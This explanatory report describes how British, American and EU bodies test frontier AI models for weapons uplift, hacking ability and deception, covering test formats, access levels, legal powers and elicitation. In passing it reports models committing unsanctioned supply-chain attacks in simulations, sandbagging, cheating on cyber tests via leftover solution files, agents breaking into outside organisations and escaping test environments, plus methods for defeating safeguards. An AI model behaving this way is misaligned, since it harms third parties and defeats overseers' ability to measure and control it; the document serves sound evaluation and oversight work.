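# How governments can test frontier AI models for weapons uplift, cyber-attack capability and deception

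## What a government evaluation of a frontier model is

A government evaluation of a frontier AI model is a set of tests that a public body runs on one of the most capable AI systems. Testers assess whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or break into a computer network, how far it can act on its own, and whether it deceives the people who oversee it. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model to the public or to outside partners. Britain's AI Security Institute had begun such evaluations by February 2024, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, a running index of its publications.

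The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave two reasons for a government to test models that developers already test themselves. First, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Second, some tests draw on very sensitive knowledge, for instance about weapons, that only a state holds.

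### Between training and release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 is now far behind it. Testers have to decide which models deserve their attention before they have tested them. The UK AI Security Institute described a rough solution in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). It chooses systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using as one guide the amount of computing that went into training, because more computing tends to bring more capability. The institute acknowledges that this could miss other risky systems.

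Developers first train a model on a very large body of text and other data, then train it further to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse certain requests. They add further protections around the model, such as filters that screen users' inputs and the model's outputs. Their own staff test the model, and often use it in their daily work, while the company decides whether and how to release it. Pre-deployment evaluations happen during this last stage. Outside testers may receive an early copy. In November 2025, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If the developer keeps adjusting the model after the tests, the version tested will differ slightly from the one the public gets.

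Testing just before release comes too late for some dangers. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic AI risk, argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that a powerful model with harmful aims could do its damage during training or while only the company's staff were using it. The AI Security Institute also thought a single round of tests before release was not enough. It wanted further rounds whenever a model in training outperformed the previous best, whenever a developer added something substantial to a released model, such as web search, and whenever outsiders found a new way around the safeguards.

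### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do, a propensity test measures what it tends to do unprompted, and a safeguard test measures how well its protections block misuse. For example, a capability test could show whether a model can explain how to pick a lock. A propensity test could show whether a model that controls a robot and has been told to fetch a parcel will pick a locked door without asking anyone. A safeguard test could show whether a user who has announced a burglary can still coax lock-picking instructions out of the model.

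UK AISI's index of its work includes tests of capability, propensity and safeguards. On capability, its staff measured in several studies how far models get through a simulated attack on a computer network. On propensity, they reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. On safeguards, in February 2026 they published an automated technique for breaking through the protections of the best-defended systems.

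The distinction matters because the three tests need different conditions. In a capability test, a model that refuses a dangerous question scores the same as one that does not know the answer, so evaluators would like a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained or configured not to refuse. A safeguard test on that version would be pointless. The setting of a propensity test has to look real, since a model may behave differently if something in the prompt suggests a test. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off, and why. Without that record, a low score on a virology test, for example, is close to meaningless, because the model may have either lacked the knowledge or refused to answer.

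### The four formats

Question sets are the cheapest format. Evaluators give the model several hundred questions, for example in graduate-level science, and a computer marks the answers. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. For open-ended answers, a second language model applies a marking scheme written by specialists, and the evaluators check a sample of its marks against human ones. Question sets cover many topics quickly, but they don't resemble the way people use models, and the AI Security Institute warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. A set also stops distinguishing between the leading models once they all score near the top, and a model trained on the questions will look more capable than it is.

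In an agent task, the model acts through software called scaffolding, which lets it use tools, see the result of each step and choose the next. A common form is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a practice computer. The exercise harms no real system and is simple to score, because the model either produces the string or does not. The same format can be used for longer tasks, up to an attack on a simulated computer network, known as a cyber range.

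Trials with human participants come closest to what a government wants to know about misuse. Some people attempt a task with the AI model and others attempt it with existing tools, such as an internet search, and the difference in their results is the uplift. A harmless relative of the weapons studies is a pilot that UK AISI and a government unit on the future of work published in February 2026, on how much AI models raise productivity in common workplace tasks. Such trials are slow and need careful design. For dangerous subjects the organisers must also find a task that is safe to set and still informative about the unsafe one. The method is not settled, either: only on 24 November 2026 did the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put out draft guidance for comment, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence",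 is what the US administration now calls AI.)

Red teaming, in which experts probe the model and follow up whatever looks interesting, is the least structured format. The experts may take the model through the steps of a predetermined scenario, or start from a broad goal, such as the AI Security Institute's example "make a lot of money", and see how far the model gets. They can notice things that no marking scheme would catch. But they usually try each scenario only once, so they can report that something happened and say little about how often it would happen again.

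Testers have weeks rather than months before a release, so they cannot do everything. In 2024, UK AISI began with automated tests, which took a few days to run and one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If the results were worrying, staff spent another week or two on hand-tailored tests. If those results were also worrying, they spent several weeks on full red teaming and perhaps a human trial. This approach is sensible, but if a quick test misses something, staff never run the slower test that would have found it. The institute listed this as an open question.

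### What a failed test leaves open

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been tested in a way that did not bring it out, and the result alone does not show which. Barnett and Thiergart therefore write that evaluations establish a lower bound on what a model can do, never an upper bound. They cite a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a class of memory errors called buffer overflows. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

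A test that finds no dangerous skill is still evidence, and how strong it is depends on how hard the testers tried. Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators think a model is as likely as not to have some dangerous skill, and that their test never gives a false alarm. Let d be the chance that the test would bring out the skill if the model had it. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the model has the skill anyway is (1 − d) / (2 − d). With a thorough test, where d is 95%, that probability falls from 50% to about 5%. With a weak one, where d is 30%, it falls only to about 41%. But nobody knows d for a new model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of a model, and in 2024 the AI Security Institute admitted it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near the ceiling of what a model can do. Getting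 a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation, and it is a good part of an evaluator's skill.

For misuse, this problem has a partial solution, which Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle. A government needs to know only what an attacker could get a model to do, not everything the model could ever do. If testers are better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, perhaps because only the testers have a helpful-only model, their failure to find a dangerous ability is some evidence that attackers would fail too. That advantage seems attainable over amateurs, but much less plausible over a hostile state with its own specialists, or over anyone once the model has leaked. The argument also does not apply to a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out, or might deliberately underperform on the test (sandbagging).

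A success also proves a capability only after someone has read the record of what the model did, because a model can reach the right answer by finding a solution file left in the test environment or by looking the answer up online. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Even a genuine success shows only that the model can do the test task, and the real task may be harder or easier.

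The other kinds of test are lopsided in the same way. One working attack proves that a safeguard has a hole, but even after a hundred attacks have failed, the next might work. One act of sabotage in a simulation shows that the model will sometimes commit sabotage, but a model may behave well only because it recognised the simulation. This is why the UK government said in its institute's founding paper that it would not designate any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions.

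### The British and American testing bodies

The government set up the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. It was then called the AI Safety Institute, and it succeeded a Frontier AI Taskforce and was, by its own account, the first state-backed organisation of its kind. Its job was to test advanced systems, do research and pass information between companies, governments and the public, but it was not to be a regulator. It took its present name on 14 February 2025 and is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The founding paper covered discrimination, privacy and effects on democracy as well as weapons, cyber attack and loss of control. The institute's 2026 publications focus heavily on security, though it still studies how chatbots influence people. Its role is growing again. On 30 November 2026 the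 prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered its expertise to AI companies and to other countries, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) promised that it would publish details of new international standards for discussion.

Its American counterpart, CAISSI, sits inside NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the EA Crux Project's online wiki dates to 2023 (*US AI Safety Institute*). In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA officials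 racing to obey that order. The 2026 change seems to have affected only the centre's name, since the U.S. Department of Commerce had already described several of its tasks in almost the same words when it was CAISI.

According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in the government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign systems and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". That last duty means the centre is not a neutral party, however good its measurements are.

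### What "independent" can mean

Both governments call their testing independent. When CAISSI, then called CAISI, arranged to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, its director, Chris Fall, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A testing body can be independent in at least five ways, and it can have some of these kinds of independence without the others.

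Two of these, having its own staff and having its own tests, are easy to recognise. A body has its own staff if the people who run and interpret the tests work for it and not for the developer. It has its own tests if it chooses which risks to look for and writes or selects the tasks itself. UK AISI is strong on both. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with recruiting top technical people into government for less than private firms pay. Other national institutes, including the American one, use its testing software, Inspect.

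A government evaluator also needs its own computers to run models on. Developers who keep a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) secret normally run it on machines they control, and testers send in questions from outside. The testers then have to trust that they are reaching the right model and that it is running properly. The International Network warns that a faulty or cut-down set-up can weaken a model in ways that are hard to see in the overall scores, and it advises evaluators to compare their results with the developer's own figures or with other published evaluations. An unreleased model may have no other published evaluations, in which case evaluators can check the developer's set-up only against the developer's own figures.

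Independence of judgement is the freedom to decide what the results mean. One protection is preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments and a draft of the report before they receive the model. This guards against pressure from a company and the influence of the evaluators' own hopes, but it does less against pressure from political leaders. The UK government promised in 2023 that its evaluations would be independent of commercial pressures, but that promise did not cover pressure from ministers. In the US, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. If the report is correct, CAISSI could have little independence from the president even if it is wholly independent of the companies.

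The last of the five is freedom to publish. In a letter to Prime Minister Burnham in November 2026, UK AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The institute published the letter because he had asked it to, and this does not show whether it could have done so against his wishes.

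Most of this is easier when a model's weights are openly published. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026, and anyone with enough computers can do the same without asking the developer. But once the weights are published, the public has the model too. To test a model before release, a government needs the developer to give it access, and UK AISI has no legal power to require this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. UK AISI kept its staff and tests but had no new American models to evaluate until access resumed 17 days later.

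## Getting the model: agreements, legal powers, depth of access and time

A government that wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer to provide it, with enough access and time for testers to learn something. A legal right to the model does not guarantee that access or time, since testers may still get only a chat window for four days. Even a company with no legal duty can choose to give them a month with a version that has no safeguards.

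### What testers can ask for

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. The paper covers all outside evaluators, private and public, and is based largely on published reports of what developers had allowed.

Testers can have three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, they send the model prompts and read its replies, sometimes including the written reasoning it produces before answering. Grey-box access gives them limited views of the inside, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, and lets them fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they choose). With white-box access, they can read and alter the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes a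 prompt) and use its gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would change its output). These categories are based on how far testers can see inside the model, so prompting a helpful-only model counts as black-box access. For a weapons test, though, it may be more useful than any of the grey-box methods.

Testers need information about the training data, the developer's deployment plans, its own test results and the safeguards. Some of this is easy to share and very useful. For example, if testers can read the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, they can tell whether the model failed to answer because it was told not to. Developers can share their test results in anything from a bare assurance to full transcripts. OpenAI once assured METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's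 internal results. Such an assurance has some value, but testers have to take the developer's word for it.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, helpful-only version, versions saved during training, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, list and performance of safeguards, assertions about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
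| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Tool set-up and settings, detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, the filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

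Testers with no early access have only the public product, whose filters hide what the model can do and whose usage limits may allow too few runs for a reliable result. At AL1 they can switch the filters off, use the helpful-only version and read the reasoning, so they can usually tell whether the model is refusing or lacks the knowledge. They will also find the more obvious ways round the safeguards. But their results depend heavily on which prompts they try, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

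AL2 adds fine-tuning, which can bring out abilities that no prompt had revealed, so testers can better estimate what the model can do at most. Access to word probabilities helps them detect rare behaviour. Suppose a model picks a forbidden option, a single word, once in 1,000 attempts. Testers who can only sample its answers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once, because 1 − 0.999ⁿ reaches 0.95 when n is about 3,000. If they can see the probabilities, they can read the 0.001 from a single attempt. The gain is smaller for long answers, since a model can word a dangerous plan in many ways. Access to the filters' responses also lets testers see how close a blocked prompt came to getting through, and adjust it.

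The access that AL3 adds is most useful for detecting deception. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, on a model's activations, and it may detect sandbagging that the model's answers don't reveal. Attacks on models' internal state have also uncovered harmful behaviour that prompt-based testing missed. However, this evidence comes from models with published weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, so the benefit for the most capable systems is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

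Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a model with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 where the decision to release depends on the tests. By that standard, a government should want at least AL2 for most of the models it cares about. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers, and government testers have already had parts of it. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, with details of known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned. The levels are based on public information, so developers may already be giving more access than the scheme reflects.

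### A week with the model

In 2025 UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator that specialises in deception, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Their paper elsewhere gives one week for both that model and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. Less than a week is too short even for the automated tests UK AISI began with in 2024, unless it has since become much faster.

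With one to three weeks, testers can run existing question sets, try basic prompting and look for obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, build scaffolding for the particular model or repeat a test that broke. These limits especially weaken a finding that the model is not dangerous.

Other kinds of access only partly make up for a short testing window. Access to the model's word probabilities, for example, saves some repeated runs, but internal reports are of little use to testers who have no time to read them. A longer window also has drawbacks. Developers have to assign staff to support the testers, the release may be delayed, and over four weeks the developer may change the model so much that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. A sensible arrangement would give testers a long window on an early version and a few days to repeat the most important tests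 on the final one.

### The United States: agreements and an executive order

CAISI obtains models through voluntary agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, agreeing to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to match the commerce secretary's directions and the president's AI Action Plan. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

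The agreements seem to provide more than the minimum. According to NIST, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, staff from other agencies may take part, and testing can take place on classified systems. The published announcement gives no minimum period or depth of access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

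President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. For that model, the government would have to rely on the CAISI agreements.

The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process is meant to measure how good models are at cyber attack and defence, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross the threshold after consulting other officials. NIST has only a consulting role. Under the voluntary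 framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will receive it early. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval before release.

The window for government access is up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", so it closes before those partners receive the model and probably well before the public does. Thirty days is the maximum, and a developer could offer only three. Even the full window is just two days longer than the minimum in AL1, which is 20 business days, or 28 calendar days.

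The order did not define "covered frontier model", and the eventual definition may be of little help to outsiders because the benchmark is classified. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that developers might not know in advance whether their models met the threshold. The Congressional Research Service identified three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer declines to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problem.

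A White House official said in August that the framework was complete and had met its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but by mid-October the administration had still not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed among the unknowns which models it covered and whether it barred developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner also called the voluntary arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) gives this view some support, as it described the administration in July as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that expects the government to intervene in its releases anyway has a strong reason to volunteer for the tests.

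### Britain: goodwill and a promised bill

UK AISI cannot apply comparable pressure and relies on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but more than two years later Parliament has not passed such a law.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, and recommended action on each. It praised UK AISI's work but observed that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

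Ministers have moved more cautiously. On 12 October the government announced a package of AI security measures. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) summarised them as "tweaks to legislation", new incident response and other steps. A few days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

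### The European Union: powers with little use so far

The European Commission has the strongest formal position. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) lists its main powers, which are to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can do so to judge whether a provider complies, if the information the provider has supplied is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, which is roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models.

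The Commission's AI Office has begun with its milder powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models that carry systemic risk. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had broken into outside organisations. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In September a Commission spokesman had warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht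 KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). All the uses of these powers reported by early December were requests for information, and no public account describes the Commission compelling access to a model and testing it.

It is also unclear whether the powers apply early enough in a model's development. Stan's article describes them as covering evaluation before release. But according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act's duties largely apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and a model still in testing may not be on any market. If the Commission loses this argument, it will be able to inspect models already on sale but will be little better placed than Britain to inspect them before release.

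The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly fills this gap for the companies that sign it. Signing is optional, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Signatories agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code doesn't define appropriate access, but it refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, though they acknowledge that others could read the text differently. The Code is more definite about time, setting a minimum of 20 business days for most systemic risks and methods. A week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls far short of that. The Code's external evaluators need not be public bodies, though, so a company could comply without giving any government access to its model.

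### Is voluntary access enough?

The best evidence for voluntary access is the amount of testing it has produced. CAISI carried out its 40-odd evaluations under unenforceable agreements, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The Commission can compel access but has so far only sent letters. The comparison is a little unfair because the Commission's powers are four months old, but it shows that much work remains between gaining a legal right to a model and completing a test.

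However, the count of completed evaluations includes only the models that developers chose to offer. The public does not know how many models they held back or how often they refused testers' requests for deeper access, and those are the cases in which a legal power would matter.

In September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold models back from UK AISI, which showed how quickly goodwill can run out. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters report, said the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gave a more basic reason, "Because they're American companies". The security argument has some force, since a model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone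 who has not yet fixed theirs, but it applies equally to British systems. If UK AISI counts as one of the "trusted partners" in Executive Order 14409, the order already places it behind American agencies in the queue. The White House may not have been the only obstacle. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

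Even the NSA, which has the central role in the American scheme, has lost some of its access to a model. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 June 2026, three weeks after Trump signed the order, that some NSA units could no longer use Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. A dispute over supply can therefore cut parts of a powerful government agency off from a model made in its own country. An institution that needs to repeat a test or check a later version can't plan around access this unreliable. The report does not show that a company blocked a safety test, because the framework for reviews did not yet exist and the NSA, which has its own uses for hacking tools, may have wanted the model for other work.

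Defenders of voluntary agreements can reply that legislation is slower. Developers now release major models every few weeks, while Britain has spent more than two years discussing a bill. CAISI could renegotiate its agreements without waiting for Congress, and NIST says it drafted them to allow a rapid response to new developments. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed a voluntary commitment between the White House and leading developers as a path towards self-regulation, though with questions unanswered. Speed is a good reason to start with agreements but a weaker reason to rely on them alone, because a statute could set out only the duty to provide access and leave the technical details to guidance that officials can revise.

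Keeping models secret is a harder problem. A developer's unreleased model is among its most valuable possessions, and the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems would create a target for attackers. A company that negotiates its own terms can insist on protections it trusts. A legal power to demand models would not make a government's computers any safer, so a state that wants that power has to earn the same trust in its security that it would need for a voluntary agreement.

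Testers also need the developer's cooperation, because they depend on its engineers to explain the tools, repair a faulty connection and notice when the model is running badly. A company acting under compulsion could supply only what the law demands. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes UK AISI as being in a delicate position between its contacts with developers and the growing calls for regulation. But a legal power need not replace cooperation. Most developers would presumably go on negotiating as before, and the government would use the power only against one that refused, which would give developers less reason to refuse.

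Voluntary access has been enough to build competent testing bodies, but it can't guarantee that they see the model that matters most. A legal duty on developers would close most of that gap for the United States. It would do less for Britain, because most leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. If Britain had had such a law in September, it would have been ordering Anthropic and OpenAI to share their models while the US government asked them to withhold them. The companies might well have obeyed the US government, at least until Britain threatened to close its market to them. The White House later changed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

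### Testing a model without seeing it

Some of the conflict over secrecy may have a technical solution. Developers worry that deep access could leak their secrets. Researchers have used word probabilities to work out details of a closed model's architecture, and white-box access might help someone recover some of its weights. An evaluator who works with several companies may also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Governments also have secrets to protect. A set of test questions about nerve agents could help an attacker, and a developer that saw the questions could train its model to do well on them.

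The simplest protection is structured access. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and testers use an interface that allows only certain operations, such as reading activations but not copying weights. The interface can log every request, and the developer can close the account on an agreed date. This is enough for much grey-box and even white-box work, but the developer may see the government's questions, and testers still have to trust the developer's set-up.

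A secure enclave deals with more of the problem. It is a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer loads its encrypted model and the government loads its encrypted test. Both sides agree beforehand which program will run and which results may leave. The hardware then produces a signed record of what it ran, which each side can check. If this works, the government learns the scores without obtaining the weights, and the developer never sees the questions. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement mathematically without revealing the data behind it, could let a developer show that a result came from a particular model.

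CAISI has signed a collaborative research and development agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing data and models without exposing them. NIST's notice of the agreement does not establish that the centre has tested a frontier model this way, and the methods are not ready for routine use at that scale. Charnock and colleagues note that the methods must become more efficient on very large computations, and that secure enclaves still need all the parties online at the same time.

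An enclave suits a fixed set of questions with a numerical score, because very little information has to leave it. It is poorly suited to red teaming, because the experts need to read the model's full answers to decide what to try next, and each answer reveals a little more about the model. An enclave also doesn't help if the developer refuses to load the model. Privacy-preserving access would remove a legitimate reason for refusing testers, which would make it easier to recognise a developer that had other reasons.

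## Measuring what a model can really do: elicitation, computing budget and statistics

Testers can produce a score within days of getting the model, such as 12 of 40 hacking exercises solved. That score depends on which exercises they chose, how they prompted the model, how long they let it work, how many attempts they allowed and who marked the results. A developer that dislikes the score can challenge any of these choices, so a government has to be able to defend them.

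### From a test run to a finding

In its best-practice document, the International Network (NAAIMES) recommends that evaluators first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, since almost any score could count as evidence of something as vague as "cyber skill". They should then choose tasks that measure it, at a difficulty where some models succeed and others fail. They also need a comparison, such as how skilled people do on the same tasks, because a score of 10% may be impressive on one test and poor on another.

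The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators reword instructions that the model misread, give it better tools or let it reason for longer, and see what raises its score. Evaluators comparing two models must score both in the same way but may prompt them differently, because a prompt that suits one model can hold back another. In all of this, evaluators assume that the model is trying to do well, and they need different tests for a model that deliberately underperforms.

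Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If evaluators try fifty prompts and report the best score, part of that score is luck. NAAIMES therefore advises them to divide the tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. It treats these percentages as a rule of thumb. When tasks are scarce, the final set may be too small to give a precise score. A suite of 70 tasks would leave only 14 to 21 for the final run, and on 20 tasks a score of 50% has a margin of error of about ±22 percentage points. An institute with few private tasks might do better to tune on public ones and save its own for the final run.

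Evaluators then do a few small runs to catch bugs before paying for the full run. In the full run, the model attempts each task several times, because its answers vary even at the most predictable setting. After scoring, evaluators read transcripts, especially of failures, to find out whether the model lacked the skill, refused, misunderstood the question or had a broken tool. Finally, they publish the score with a range of uncertainty and the settings they used.

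### How much computing to allow

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and evaluators usually stop a run after a fixed number of tokens. Until recently the limit made little difference, because agents that did not solve a task early tended to lose track of what they had done and get stuck.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reported that this had changed, with recent models making good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators typically allow. UK AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private cyber tasks. The limits were unusually high, at 50 million tokens per attempt at UK AISI and 1,000 steps at Irregular, and both used software that helped the model keep track of a long history. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only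 when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, UK AISI described a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add a little over 5 points, and the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens. A single run at the 50-million limit cost UK AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60; the expense comes from running many tasks many times.

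These results covered only cyber tasks, but McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the work to other fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and added earlier UK AISI data from two cyber tests. Each model attempted each task five times under each set of conditions. On the public benchmarks, the effects of allowing extra tokens beyond the usual limit varied widely.

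| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

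The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The two software benchmarks gained little partly because evaluators already give them generous token limits. UK AISI's summary of the research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that results on them improved by about 25% when measured from 1 million tokens to 10 million. HealthBench gained almost nothing even though its usual limit is low.

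According to UK AISI, extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues tested part of this by telling the models, in half the runs, whether each answer they submitted was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions then added 25 points, compared with 9 without feedback. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit to a real user, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, and the user would not know which one. On three of the five benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference to whether the model eventually succeeded. Because feedback can matter on some tasks, evaluators should give the model the feedback that an attacker would have, which is immediate for a hacker trying an exploit but might take weeks for someone following a model's advice on growing a virus.

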